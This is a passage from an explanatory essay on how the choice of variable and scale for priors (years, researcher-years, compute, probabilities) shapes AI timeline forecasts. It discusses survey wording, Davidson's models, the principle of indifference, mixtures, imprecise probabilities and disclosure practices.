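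The cause could be something else about the questions. For example, asking when the chance will reach 90% implies that it will reach 90%, while asking for a probability at a given date leaves more room for doubt. A direct test of partition dependence would give two randomly assigned groups the same question with different lists of dates, such as 10, 20 and 40 years for one and 20, 40 and 80 for the other.

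Scale also matters when combining the answers. For the number of years until a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, the average answer was 1,310 and the median was 20, because a few researchers gave enormous numbers. Averaging probabilities instead avoids this problem, since no probability can exceed 100%, but it gives a different result. Adamczewski prefers the median, partly because it gives the same curve whether one combines years or probabilities. The median does this because any increasing change of scale keeps the answers in the same order.

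Grace and colleagues also made a forecast from a third scale. They asked researchers what fraction of the progress to human-level performance their field had made since they joined it. If a field has covered a third of the distance in ten years, for instance, the rest will take another 20 at the same speed. The median result was 19 years. This calculation assumes steady progress, but 60% of the researchers said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field.

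### Tasks and occupations

The definition of the milestone made an even larger difference in the survey. Some researchers answered questions about high-level machine intelligence, meaning the automation of all tasks, and others about the full automation of labour, when machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave full automation of labour a 50% chance by 2116, compared with 2047 for high-level machine intelligence. The dates for a 10% chance were 2037 and 2027.

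Grace and colleagues found this surprising because an occupation seems to consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able, or nearly able, to do every occupation. The corresponding gap was 104 years in 2022 and about 75 in 2016.

This gap is mainly about wording and definition, since both milestones use the same scales of years and probabilities. Researchers may think that an occupation involves more than its separate tasks. Also, only the questions about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering about all occupations, researchers had to predict the automation of four particular ones, including surgeon and AI researcher, and then name an occupation they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking about the hardest case first could easily have led them to give later dates.

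Adamczewski treats tasks and occupations as two versions of one question and combines them, which gives a median of 2073. He says one could reasonably object that expert opinion is "undefined or unstable" when it depends so much on the question. He also looked at 20 articles that cited the survey. Seven reported at least one of the two forecasts, and six of those gave only the earlier one, for tasks.

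Newer forecasts don't settle this issue. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts' median forecast for AGI is 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The paper uses its own definition of AGI and doesn't compare different ways of asking the question.

### Flat priors in experts' numbers

Partition dependence can put a flat prior into a model even if the modeller never chose one. In the earlier example, software has a doubling time between 4 and 12 months. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 40% chance that it is under six months, and a modeller asks for the probability of each of four equal ranges of doubling time. Equal shares would give the range from 4 to 6 months a probability of 25%, as a flat prior over doubling time does. If the expert gives 30% weight to equal shares, about as much as in the job question,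 they report 35.5%.

If the modeller instead uses four equal ranges of doublings per year, splitting the probability equally among them would give 50%, and the expert reports 43%. The model's input changes by 7.5 percentage points, although the expert's beliefs and the possible doubling times are the same. Adding more experts wouldn't remove the difference if they all answered on the same scale.

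If the modeller asks the question both ways, the difference between the answers reveals the bias but not which answer is better. In the hottest-day question, we can defend 1/7 as a starting point because the week has seven similar days, but a range of doubling times has no such natural division.

Forecasters could compare the surveys' past predictions with what happened to learn whether researchers are more accurate when they give years or probabilities. That would help in designing the next survey. But a question format's success wouldn't show that a flat prior belongs on its scale, because the format might do well by offsetting some other error, such as a tendency to predict dates that are too late.

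## Whether the choice of variable brings in empirical knowledge

A forecaster who uses a flat prior still needs a reason for choosing one variable over another. Critics of the principle of indifference object that any such reason is already knowledge about the quantity. Their argument goes as follows:

1. A prior can be flat over one variable and its linear functions, but not over every other description of the same quantity.
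2. Someone who knows nothing about the quantity has no reason to prefer one variable to another.
3. A person who chooses a variable therefore either knows something about the quantity or chooses arbitrarily.

In both cases, the probabilities don't come from ignorance, and a forecaster who presents them as free of assumptions has smuggled one in.

In 1922, the statistician Ronald Fisher objected that the flat prior Bayes and Laplace had used for an unknown chance p turns complete ignorance into exact knowledge of how p is distributed, and that other priors are equally justified. For example, one could describe the chance by an angle θ, with sin θ = 2p − 1, and make θ uniform. The density of p is then 1/(π√(p(1 − p))), which is also the Jeffreys prior for a coin. After 64 failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1.5% if the prior is uniform in p and 0.8% if it is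 uniform in θ.

Another old complaint is that Laplace's definition of probability is circular unless he can say independently which cases are equally possible. In an early draft of his paper on ignorance, Norton suggests that Laplace treated "equally possible" as a basic term that needed no definition.

In the published version, Norton argues that we can properly assign equal probabilities only if we know enough to identify the right way to divide the possibilities. He concludes that an "ignorance prior" is at best a "partial ignorance prior".

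Norton supports the second step with a number x that we know only to lie between 0 and 1. The number 1 − x also lies between 0 and 1, and subtracting it from 1 returns x. The two descriptions are alike, so they should have the same distribution, which puts the median of x at 0.5. But 1 − √(2x − x²) also lies between 0 and 1, and applying this function twice returns x too. By the same reasoning, the median is 0.293. Both medians can be right only if x has no chance of lying between 0.293 and 0.5. Repeating the comparison at other points leaves no probability anywhere. Swanson found a similar conflict and blamed it on the second description, which he thought changes our background knowledge. On either account, knowing only the range of x doesn't tell us which variable to use.

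The argument is about where the probabilities come from, not how good they are. A forecaster can answer it by stating and defending the empirical knowledge behind the choice of variable.

### Davidson's reasons for percentage increases

Davidson does state his reasons. When he forecasts AGI from research effort, each trial is a 1% increase in total researcher-years. He derives this choice from an economic model of research:

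dA/dt = δLA^φ

Here A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. If the exponent φ is positive, past progress makes researchers more productive, and if φ is negative, past progress makes new ideas harder to find.

If φ is below 1, dividing both sides by A^φ and integrating over time gives

A = kR^m, with m = 1/(1 − φ)

where R is total researcher-years and k is another constant. A 1% increase in R therefore always raises A by the same percentage. For example, if φ is 0.5, then m is 2 and A rises by 2.01%. If each 1% rise in technology is equally likely to bring AGI, each 1% rise in researcher-years is too. The exact value of φ doesn't matter as long as it is below 1. If φ were exactly 1, every researcher-year would raise technology by the same percentage, and the natural trial would be a single researcher-year.

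The choice therefore rests on the following claims:

| Claim | Davidson's support for it | Evidence that could overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| φ is below 1 | In the twentieth century, the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology grew at a roughly constant rate | A field in which technology grows faster in proportion to the number of researchers |
| Each 1% rise in technology is equally likely to be enough | His impression that impressive breakthroughs don't become more frequent with each 1% rise | A count of breakthroughs that shows they do |
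| The effort needed is uncertain by several orders of magnitude | His own uncertainty about how hard AGI is | Comparable projects that all needed similar amounts of effort |

The claim about φ is the easiest to test. If we measure technology by software efficiency, m is the same as r, the returns to software research in takeoff models. Forethought's range for r, from 0.4 to 3.6, corresponds to values of φ from −1.5 to 0.72. φ would reach 1 only if r were infinite.

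The claim about equal 1% rises is harder to test because the level of technology has no natural unit. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a 1% rise is one point at a score of 100 and 1.5 points at a score of 150. In the AI Futures Project's model, each point represents the same percentage increase in effective compute, so a 1% rise on the index represents a larger percentage increase in effective compute at 150 than at 100. Someone who counts breakthroughs must first decide which measure to use, and so faces the problem of parameterization again.

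These claims greatly affect the forecast. Suppose that a typical research field grows by 4.3% a year and has a 25% chance of success in its first century, as in Davidson's central case, and that AI research started at the same size but grew by 11% a year. Someone in 2020 who knows that AGI hasn't arrived would then give it an 8% chance of arriving by 2036 if they count percentage increases. Counting single researcher-years would give 73%, because most of the research done by 2036 would take place after 2020.

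Davidson also rejects single researcher-years because of the forecasts they produce. If the field keeps growing by 11% a year, the chance of success levels off at about 10% a year and stays there even after a thousand years of failure. He finds this unreasonable, since a long record of failure should make us think the task is hard. The objection is sensible, but it means he chooses the variable partly by looking at the forecast, so the variable can't give that forecast fully independent support.

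The exercise made Davidson more suspicious of priors that appeal to simplicity, symmetry or maximum entropy. He recommends basing a prior on comparable cases wherever possible.

### Huemer's rule for choosing the variable

Michael Huemer thinks we can often find the right variable by asking what explains what. In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009), he proposes applying the principle of indifference at the most basic level of explanation. Causes are more basic than their effects, earlier events than later ones, and parts than wholes.

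One of Huemer's examples is a 100-mile drive that took between one and two hours, so the average speed was between 50 and 100 miles per hour. A flat prior over the time gives a probability of 1/2 that the drive took less than an hour and a half. A flat prior over the speed gives 2/3. He chooses 2/3, because the car's speed determines how long the trip takes and not the other way round.

Huemer uses the same rule to defend Laplace's flat prior over an unknown chance. If the chance explains the individual outcomes, it is the more basic quantity. But some philosophers think laws and chances only summarize what happens. Huemer accepts that, on their view, every sequence of outcomes should be equally probable, so past outcomes are no guide to future ones. The case for Laplace's prior therefore depends on a view about what laws of nature are.

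Even at the basic level, Huemer has to decide how to divide the possibilities. He thinks a law that guarantees an outcome is different in kind from a law that gives it a chance of 1, so he considers giving half the probability to deterministic laws. After a single success, the probability of another is then 83%, compared with 67% under Laplace's rule. He calls 83% "scarcely believable" and suggests further divisions that would lower it.

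In the cube factory, which variable is more basic depends on the machinery. The side length explains the volume if a machine cuts the iron to a set length, but the volume explains the side length if the machine pours a measured amount of iron into an adjustable mould. Someone who knows only the range of sizes can't tell which is more basic. In *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, Smithson also finds it unclear how the rule would apply to the cubes.

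The rule works better for compute and years. If AGI arrives when training compute passes some threshold, the threshold and the growth of compute together explain the date. This is a reason to put the prior on the threshold and calculate the dates from it. But the growth of compute also depends on AI progress, since companies will spend $100 billion on a training run only if earlier systems look promising.

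The rule also doesn't determine whether the prior should be flat over FLOP or over orders of magnitude, and the forecast depends greatly on this choice. A threshold of 10³⁰ FLOP and a threshold of 30 on the logarithmic scale are the same fact, so neither explains the other.

Smithson discusses the more general objection that we usually learn what explains what from experience, but Huemer needs the prior before any experience can count as evidence. Huemer answers that we should start with the competing theories. For example, if we don't know whether certain emotions cause certain political beliefs, the beliefs cause the emotions, or the link is a coincidence, we can give each theory a probability of 1/3. We then apply the principle again within each theory.

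Smithson replies that there are different ways to list the theories. Suppose a process has produced outcome A 98 times in a row. One theory is that the chance of A is fixed, and another is that it was fixed until now but has just dropped to zero. Both theories fit the record equally well. If they start with equal probabilities and have no serious rival, the chance that the next outcome is A is about 50%, compared with 99% under the first theory alone. A rule of equal probabilities gives no grounds for dismissing the second theory, though most people would dismiss it.

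### Knowing that a quantity is a scale

Another defence is that choosing a variable does take knowledge, but the knowledge can be very weak. To choose a log-uniform prior, one need only know that the quantity is positive and that its rough size is unknown. This is the reasoning behind the 1/x prior, which Jaynes derived by requiring two people measuring in different units to use the same distribution.

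Norton denies that the two people are in the same state of knowledge. If one measures a time in minutes and the other in seconds, both know that the number of seconds will be 60 times the number of minutes. The two descriptions of wine and water have no such difference. He allows that ignoring the difference in units may be plausible, but then the prior rests on that judgement and not on a perfect symmetry.

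A bigger difficulty for forecasters is that they also need to know where the scale starts. The time from 1956 to AGI and the time from 2020 to AGI are both positive quantities. Suppose someone in 2020 is sure that AGI will take between 1 and 6,336 more years, which is between 65 and 6,400 years after 1956. A log-uniform prior over the time since 1956 gives a 4.5% chance of AGI by 2036, while a log-uniform prior over the time since 2020 gives 32%. The unit, the range of dates and the kind of prior are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from where the scale starts.

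The same problem arises for compute, where the variable could be the total AGI needs or the amount it needs beyond the largest training run so far. The total seems the better choice, since a new training run usually has to repeat the computation of earlier ones. That is a good reason, but it depends on empirical knowledge of how developers train AI systems.

### Every prior as a judgement

Subjective Bayesians treat probabilities as a person's degrees of belief. On their view, every prior is a judgement, and calling some priors "uninformative" is a mistake. A forecaster who uses a log-uniform prior over compute should say that they find each order of magnitude about equally likely.

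*The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) defends a moderate version of this view. It argues that people can consistently match their beliefs to any objective chances they know, such as giving 1/2 to heads when they know a coin is fair, without spreading their remaining beliefs evenly.

Norton also welcomes more modest names for priors, such as "priors constructed by some formal rule". In a note to his draft, he considers whether subjective Bayesians escape the principle of indifference, since they may choose any prior that the evidence allows. He argues that the full range of priors they permit already conforms to the principle. If the evidence doesn't distinguish wine from water, every permitted prior that favours wine has a matching one that favours water, so the range is symmetric between the two liquids. But a forecaster who reports one probability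 has picked a single prior from the range, and that prior may favour one liquid.

The main weakness of the subjective view is that it permits too much. Subjective Bayesians often reply that people with different priors will come to agree as data accumulate. Huemer points out that after any finite amount of data, some priors will still lead to probabilities that differ by as much as one likes. For AGI, even ordinary priors still give different probabilities after 64 years without a success.

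In his later book *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton makes a related complaint about Bayesian methods in general. He argues that the prior probabilities have to come from outside the calculation, and that choosing them affects the result more than the mathematics does. A forecaster who admits that a prior is a judgement still has to give other people a reason to share it.

### The information in the end points

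Choosing the limits of a range also brings in empirical knowledge. In Davidson's log-uniform model, the limits of 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ FLOP rest on substantial claims about brains and evolution.

The table compares how the limits and the flat shape affect the chance that 6.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP is enough for AGI, given that GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP was not. Every row leaves 20% of the original probability above the upper limit.

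| Lower limit | Upper limit | Density over orders of magnitude | Chance that 6.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 10⁴¹ | Flat | 28% |
| 10²¹ | 10³¹ | Flat | 63% |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁶ | Flat | 39% |
| 10²¹ | 10⁵¹ | Flat | 18% |
| 10¹⁵ | 10⁴¹ | Flat | 26% |
| 10²¹ | 10⁴¹ | Falls steadily to half its starting value | 33% |
| 10²¹ | 10⁴¹ | Rises steadily to twice its starting value | 23% |

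Tilting the density changes the chance by about five percentage points in either direction. Lowering the upper limit by five orders of magnitude raises the chance by 11 points, and lowering the limit by ten orders of magnitude raises the chance by 35. A forecaster who is confident about the logarithmic scale should therefore usually spend more time on the upper limit than on whether the density is exactly flat.

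The lower limit hardly matters here because GPT-3 has already passed it. If the model didn't reserve 20% of its probability for requirements above the upper limit, the lower limit wouldn't matter at all, because ruling out everything below GPT-3 would leave the same flat prior wherever the range had started.

Davidson warns that an arbitrary upper limit makes the probability of each trial arbitrary too. He therefore uses a uniform or log-uniform prior only when he has a reason to expect AGI before some limit.

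Confidence in the limit also matters, especially in his trial-based models, where a small change in confidence about a distant limit has a large effect at the other end of the range. Suppose that AGI needs at least 10²⁰ FLOP, each order of magnitude is a trial, and there is one virtual success. If we are 90% sure that 10⁴⁰ FLOP is enough, the model gives a 31% chance that AGI needs less than 10²¹ FLOP. If we are 95% sure, that chance rises to 49%.

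### What observation would change the variable?

Forecasters can check whether their choice of variable relies on empirical knowledge by asking what observation would lead them to change it. Someone who counts human researcher-years might stop if AI systems began to do most of the research. If AI improved rapidly while the largest training runs stayed the same size, that would count against using training compute.

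In these cases, the choice of variable is a hypothesis about how something works. The forecaster can give evidence for it and should drop it if the evidence turns out to be wrong.

In a takeoff model, no single measurement could justify choosing r over 1/r, or the reverse, because anyone who measures one has also measured the other. Without some further reason, the choice is a convention, but it can double the estimated chance that progress accelerates.

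Measurements of r from many technologies could help in choosing between r and 1/r. If the values were spread evenly between 1/2 and 2, a flat prior over r would describe them better than a flat prior over 1/r. But someone with these measurements could use their distribution as the prior, and would no longer need to assume a flat one.

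## What a forecaster can do when no scale is privileged

A forecaster who can't justify choosing one variable over the others can combine the scales, check what each one implies, report a range instead of a single probability, or find measurements that make the result depend less on the prior.

### Mixing several scales

A mixture is a weighted average of the priors on the different scales. In the cube factory, equal weights on the flat priors over side, area and volume give a probability of (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8)/3, or 29%, that a cube has a side of at most 1 cm.

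The weights should change as evidence comes in. Suppose we treat the three priors as rival theories of how the factory's cubes vary, and the first cube turns out to be small. The probability of this was 1/2 if sides are uniform, four times what it was if volumes are uniform. By Bayes' rule, the weights change from equal to 4:2:1, and the probability that the next cube is small rises to 37.5%.

Davidson uses a mixture for his overall forecast of AGI, and explains with an example why the weights can't stay fixed. Alex gives 50% to the theory that each press of a red button has an even chance of making a sound, and 50% to the theory that the button never makes one. If he keeps these weights fixed, he gives each press a 25% chance of making a sound, so the chance of three silent presses is 0.75³, or 42%. But that chance must be at least 50%, because he gives 50% to the button never making a sound.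 If he updates the weights after each press, the chance of three silent presses is 56%, which is consistent with that minimum.

In his central case, Davidson starts with 30% each on calendar years, researcher-years and compute, and 10% on AGI being impossible. He then updates these weights on the absence of AGI by 2020. The following table reworks the calculation from his inputs, with $1 billion spent on the largest training run in 2036:

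| Scale | Starting weight | Chance it gave to no AGI by 2020 | Weight in 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 30% | 82% | 33% | 4% |
| Researcher-years | 30% | 65% | 26% | 8% |
| Compute (three models) | 30% | 72% | 28% | 14% |
| AGI is impossible | 10% | 100% | 13% | 0% |

The weighted average of the last column is 7.4%. Davidson gets 7.5%, which he rounds to 8%. Updating the weights hardly matters here, since the starting weights would have given 7.6%. Updating matters more when one component gave AGI a high probability of arriving by now. With calendar years and equal weights on first-year chances of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000, updating lowers the forecast from 9.5% to 5.4%, because the weight on 1/10 falls from a third to 7%.

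The obvious objection is that the weights are another prior. Davidson says he set them by intuition. He thought compute and researcher-years deserved more weight because they use more information, but less because they rely on more speculative reasoning, and he judged that these roughly cancelled. If we instead put 60% on calendar years, 20% on researcher-years and 10% on compute, the forecast is 5%. Swapping the weights on calendar years and compute raises it to 10%.

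Equal weights also bring back the partition problem. The compute scale contains three models, with starting weights of 5%, 10% and 15%. If we gave each of the five models in the mixture a weight of 18%, the forecast would be 8.4% instead of 7.4%.

Still, a mixture limits the damage from choosing one bad scale, and 5% to 10% is a narrower range than the 4% to 14% from the separate scales. But a mixture can't correct an error that the scales share. Models that depend on the first-year chance of 1/300 make up 65% of the starting weight, so if that number is much too low, most of the mixture's weight is on forecasts that are too low.

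### Checking what a prior implies

Forecasters can also judge a prior by the predictions it leads to. In a prior predictive check, they draw input values from the prior, run the model with them, and look at its predictions for observable quantities, which can include quantities in past years. If the predictions are absurd, something is wrong with the prior or the model.

For example, suppose a model assumes that ten people worked on AI in 1956 and that their number has grown by a constant percentage each year. The modeller isn't sure of the growth rate and gives it a flat prior between 0% and 50%. Growth of 25% a year, the middle of the range, implies 13 million AI researchers in 2019. Any rate above about 38% implies more AI researchers than people on Earth, and the prior gives such rates a probability of 23%.

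| Prior over yearly growth | Median number of AI researchers in 2019 | Chance that they outnumber humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Flat from 0% to 50% | 13 million | 23% |
| Log-uniform from 1% to 50% | 740 | 7% |
| Flat from 3% to 21% | 13,000 | 0% |

Davidson cites a count of 22,400 researchers who published in 2019. The last row, which uses the range of growth estimates in his sources, has the median closest to that count. The log-uniform prior still fails the check, so the modeller had to lower the upper limit as well as change the scale.

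Laplace's rule fails a similar check, as its forecasts for the first years after 1956 show. Davidson's own models have a milder fault. They assign AGI a higher probability in the first year of research than in any later year, although he thinks 1970 was a more plausible date than 1957.

To see how much this matters, he tried models in which AGI requires several independent achievements. In these models, the chance of success starts very low, rises for some decades and slowly falls. He kept the chance of AGI in the first century at about 25%, as in his central case. The forecast for 2036 using calendar years rose from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. The models assume only that at least one achievement is still missing, so they include no judgement about how much of the work remains.

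A forecaster can also check how a prior responds to evidence. If Davidson puts 20% on AGI being impossible and uses a first-year chance of 1/10, the failure to build AGI by 2020 raises that 20% to 67%. He finds such a large change implausible and takes it as a strong reason to use first-year chances below 1/20.

These checks use knowledge, so a prior that has passed them no longer represents ignorance. This matters only to someone who claims that it does. A forecaster who knows that the number of AI researchers doesn't exceed the world's population has no reason to ignore that fact when choosing a prior.

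Counting evidence twice is a more practical danger. If a modeller adjusts the growth rate until the model predicts 22,400 researchers, that count can't also be independent evidence for the model. Davidson likewise warns against giving a model a low starting weight because it predicted early AGI, since the later update already lowers its weight for that reason.

A check can rule out bad priors, but several may pass. A log-uniform prior over compute and a trial-based model are both compatible with the absence of AGI so far, but they give different probabilities that AGI will arrive within the next tenfold increase in compute.

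### Reporting a range of probabilities

If several priors remain, a forecaster can decline to choose between them and use imprecise probability, which represents a person's beliefs by a set of probability distributions instead of one. The philosopher Bradley doubts that probability theory is the only adequate model of uncertainty and prefers these sets. Elkin applies such sets to complete ignorance and to disagreement between equally informed people.

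The approach is attractive because it removes the contradiction in the cube factory example. A set that contains the flat priors over side, area and volume gives a probability range of 1/8 to 1/2 for a small cube, and the forecaster doesn't have to assert any one prior's answer. Vallinder calls the general view imprecise Bayesianism, and notes that people sometimes defend it by arguing that beliefs shouldn't be more precise than the evidence.

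However, someone who starts with a very wide set of priors may never learn anything, which philosophers call belief inertia. The forecaster updates each prior separately by Bayes' rule, and for any finite amount of data, a wide enough set contains priors whose predictions barely change. Suppose the set for a coin's bias allows any number of virtual heads and virtual tails, and the coin lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. A prior with a million virtual heads and one virtual tail still gives heads a probability of 99.95% on the next toss, and the opposite prior gives 0.05%. More extreme priors come even closer to 0 and 1, so the reported range is the same as before the first toss.

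The usual solution is to exclude priors that barely respond to evidence. If each prior's virtual observations must add up to two, the range for the next toss shrinks to 49.9% to 50.1%. The forecaster doesn't have to pick a single prior but still has to choose this total, which largely determines the range for an event that has never happened. After 64 yearly trials without AGI, a total of two gives a range of 0% to 36% for the next 16 years, and a total of ten gives 0% to 88%.

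The philosophers Roger White and James Joyce disagreed in 2010 about whether it is reasonable to use sets of probabilities. White imagined a claim about which you know nothing, so your range of probabilities for it is 0 to 1. A friend who knows whether the claim is true paints over both sides of a fair coin, then writes "true" on one side and "false" on the other, with the correct word on the heads side. You watch the coin land with "true" facing up, but you can't see whether that side is heads.

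The coin has now landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so heads and the claim must have the same probability. If you keep the range of 0 to 1 for the claim, you must now give heads that range too, even though you know the coin is fair and gave heads a probability of 1/2 before the toss. The same would have happened if "false" had come up, so you could have predicted the change before the toss. White thought this absurd and defended giving the claim a probability of 1/2 from the start, as the principle of indifference does.

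Joyce replied that the writing is evidence about the coin, and its strength depends on how probable the claim is. Someone who gave the claim a probability of 90% should now give heads 90%, and someone who gave it 10% should give heads 10%. Someone with no probability for the claim therefore doesn't know how to read the evidence and can't keep treating heads as an even chance.

Joyce explains in his reply why the range spreads, and the calculation is correct for every prior in the set. But White's example shows a drawback, since looking at relevant evidence can leave a person with a less definite opinion than before. White's alternative also has a drawback, because a probability of 1/2 is easy to defend for a claim and its denial, but the cube factory has no such obvious pair of cases.

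A similar dispute arose in 2025 over the AI timelines model behind *AI 2027*. A critic pointed out that a very wide distribution can still be too precise, because it has one exact median. In the critic's view, a forecaster with no reason to favour 40 or 50 as a median should keep both and everything in between. The critic would trust intuition to reject 2060 in favour of 2030 as a median date for AGI, but doubted that good records in forecasting politics show that people can make finer distinctions about AGI, which is less familiar and offers little feedback.

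Another participant objected that this amounted to refusing to state a median, and that forecasters had done reasonably well on increasingly unfamiliar questions. One of the model's authors agreed that nobody could determine the inputs precisely, but thought the model was still useful because it introduced a new framework and made the team's reasoning easier to follow.

The author's defence is compatible with the critic's proposal, because a forecaster can run a model with several medians as easily as with one. For example, the simple coding-uplift forecast could keep its framework and report its full range of 8 to 21 months, which would show how much the result depends on the doubling time.

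A range is harder to act on. Suppose that preparing for AGI before 2036 costs 1 unit and saves 12 units if it arrives by then. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance is above 8.3%. The calendar-year scale gives 4% and the compute scale gives 14%, so they recommend opposite actions. The following rules can then lead to different decisions:

- Averaging the scales with Davidson's weights gives 7.4%, so one shouldn't prepare.
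- A rule that rejects an option only if every prior favours another allows either choice.
- A rule that minimizes the largest expected regret favours preparing. Regret here is the expected loss compared with the better choice. It is at most 0.5 units for preparing, if the calendar-year scale is right, and at most 0.7 for not preparing, if the compute scale is right.

One academic reviewer of Davidson's report preferred a weighted version of the regret rule, because averaging into one probability hides how little confidence the forecaster has in it. A forecaster who reports a range therefore gives decision-makers more information but leaves them to choose a decision rule.

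### Replacing part of the prior with measurements

Better data can make the choice of prior less important, as they did for climate sensitivity. In 2026 the AI Futures Project looked for better measurements on which to base its forecasts of the Automated Coder. It had relied on METR's time horizon, but nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one is enough. The project therefore added two other methods, and each forecaster gave weights to all three:

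| Measurement | What the forecasters extrapolate | What they still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Length of software tasks that AI can complete | The horizon required, and whether its doublings get easier |
| Coding uplift | How much AI speeds up software engineers | The present uplift and how quickly it is growing |
| Revenue | Yearly revenue of the leading AI company | The revenue a company would have on reaching the milestone |

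The forecasters gave coding uplift the most weight because it is closest to the milestone. Time horizon is easier to measure, but its connection to the milestone is less clear. For revenue, they fitted a curve relating it to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each additional 15 points on the index has gone with about ten times as much revenue.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him basically the same date. He had guessed the inputs without working out the results in his head, and took the agreement as a reason to be somewhat more confident.

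The agreement is weaker evidence than three separate studies would provide, because the same person chose the inputs for all three methods. Someone who already expects an Automated Coder soon may unintentionally choose a low revenue requirement and a short doubling time. The project acknowledged that its forecasters might have been biased in this way. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but one had seen the output of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift inputs.

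Such a bias can shift a forecast by more than a year. If revenue grows sixfold a year, it takes 1.3 years to increase tenfold and 2.6 years to increase a hundredfold, so a forecaster who is unsure which increase the milestone requires can arrive at either date from the same revenue data.

The three methods also share the rest of the model, including its assumptions about the growth of effective compute. An error there would move all three dates in the same direction. Suppose each method has a typical error (standard deviation) of two years. If the errors are independent, the average of the three dates has a typical error of 1.2 years. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8, the typical error of the average is 1.9 years, so adding the second and third methods barely reduces it. Correlated errors would also tend to keep the dates close together even when all three were wrong.

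Independent teams could test the agreement by each choosing the inputs for one method without seeing the others' results. Comparing earlier predictions with what happened also helps. The project estimates that AI progress has been about 70% to 90% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted, though this figure depends on which measures it includes and how it averages them.

Measurements don't remove the problem of scale either, because a forecaster has to choose which quantity to extrapolate. Kokotajlo's simple forecast of 21 months assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. With his inputs, uplift itself is now growing at a rate that would double it in ten months. If that rate stayed constant instead, uplift would start from the same level and speed but take 33 months to rise from 2 to the required 20.

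An uplift of 1 means that AI provides no help, which is a good reason to use uplift minus one, but a longer series of measurements could still favour the other scale.

### What a model report should disclose

Readers can judge a prior only if they know how the forecaster chose it. For every input that strongly affects the result, a report should state the variable, the range, the reason for both, and the result on at least one rival scale. For the simple uplift forecast, this could take five lines:

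| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Variable | Coding uplift minus one, growing exponentially |
| Range | Doubling time of 2 to 5 months, with 5 as the central estimate |
| Reason | An uplift of 1 means no help from AI; the doubling times come from employee surveys and colleagues' judgement |
| Result | 8 to 21 months, with 21 as the central estimate |
| Result on a rival scale | 33 months instead of 21 if uplift itself grows exponentially |

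A modeller should also say which inputs they chose or changed after seeing the results. If the model is a mixture, they should report each component's result as well as the average, so that readers can apply their own weights. Davidson does this and also provides an online tool where people can enter their own inputs.

The rival scale should be one that an informed person might use, such as doubling time instead of growth rate. Readers would learn very little from a long list of stranger transformations. If a reasonable rival changes the answer by a few percentage points, the forecaster can mention it briefly. If it doubles the answer, the forecaster should put both numbers in the summary, so that people who read only the headline forecast will see them.
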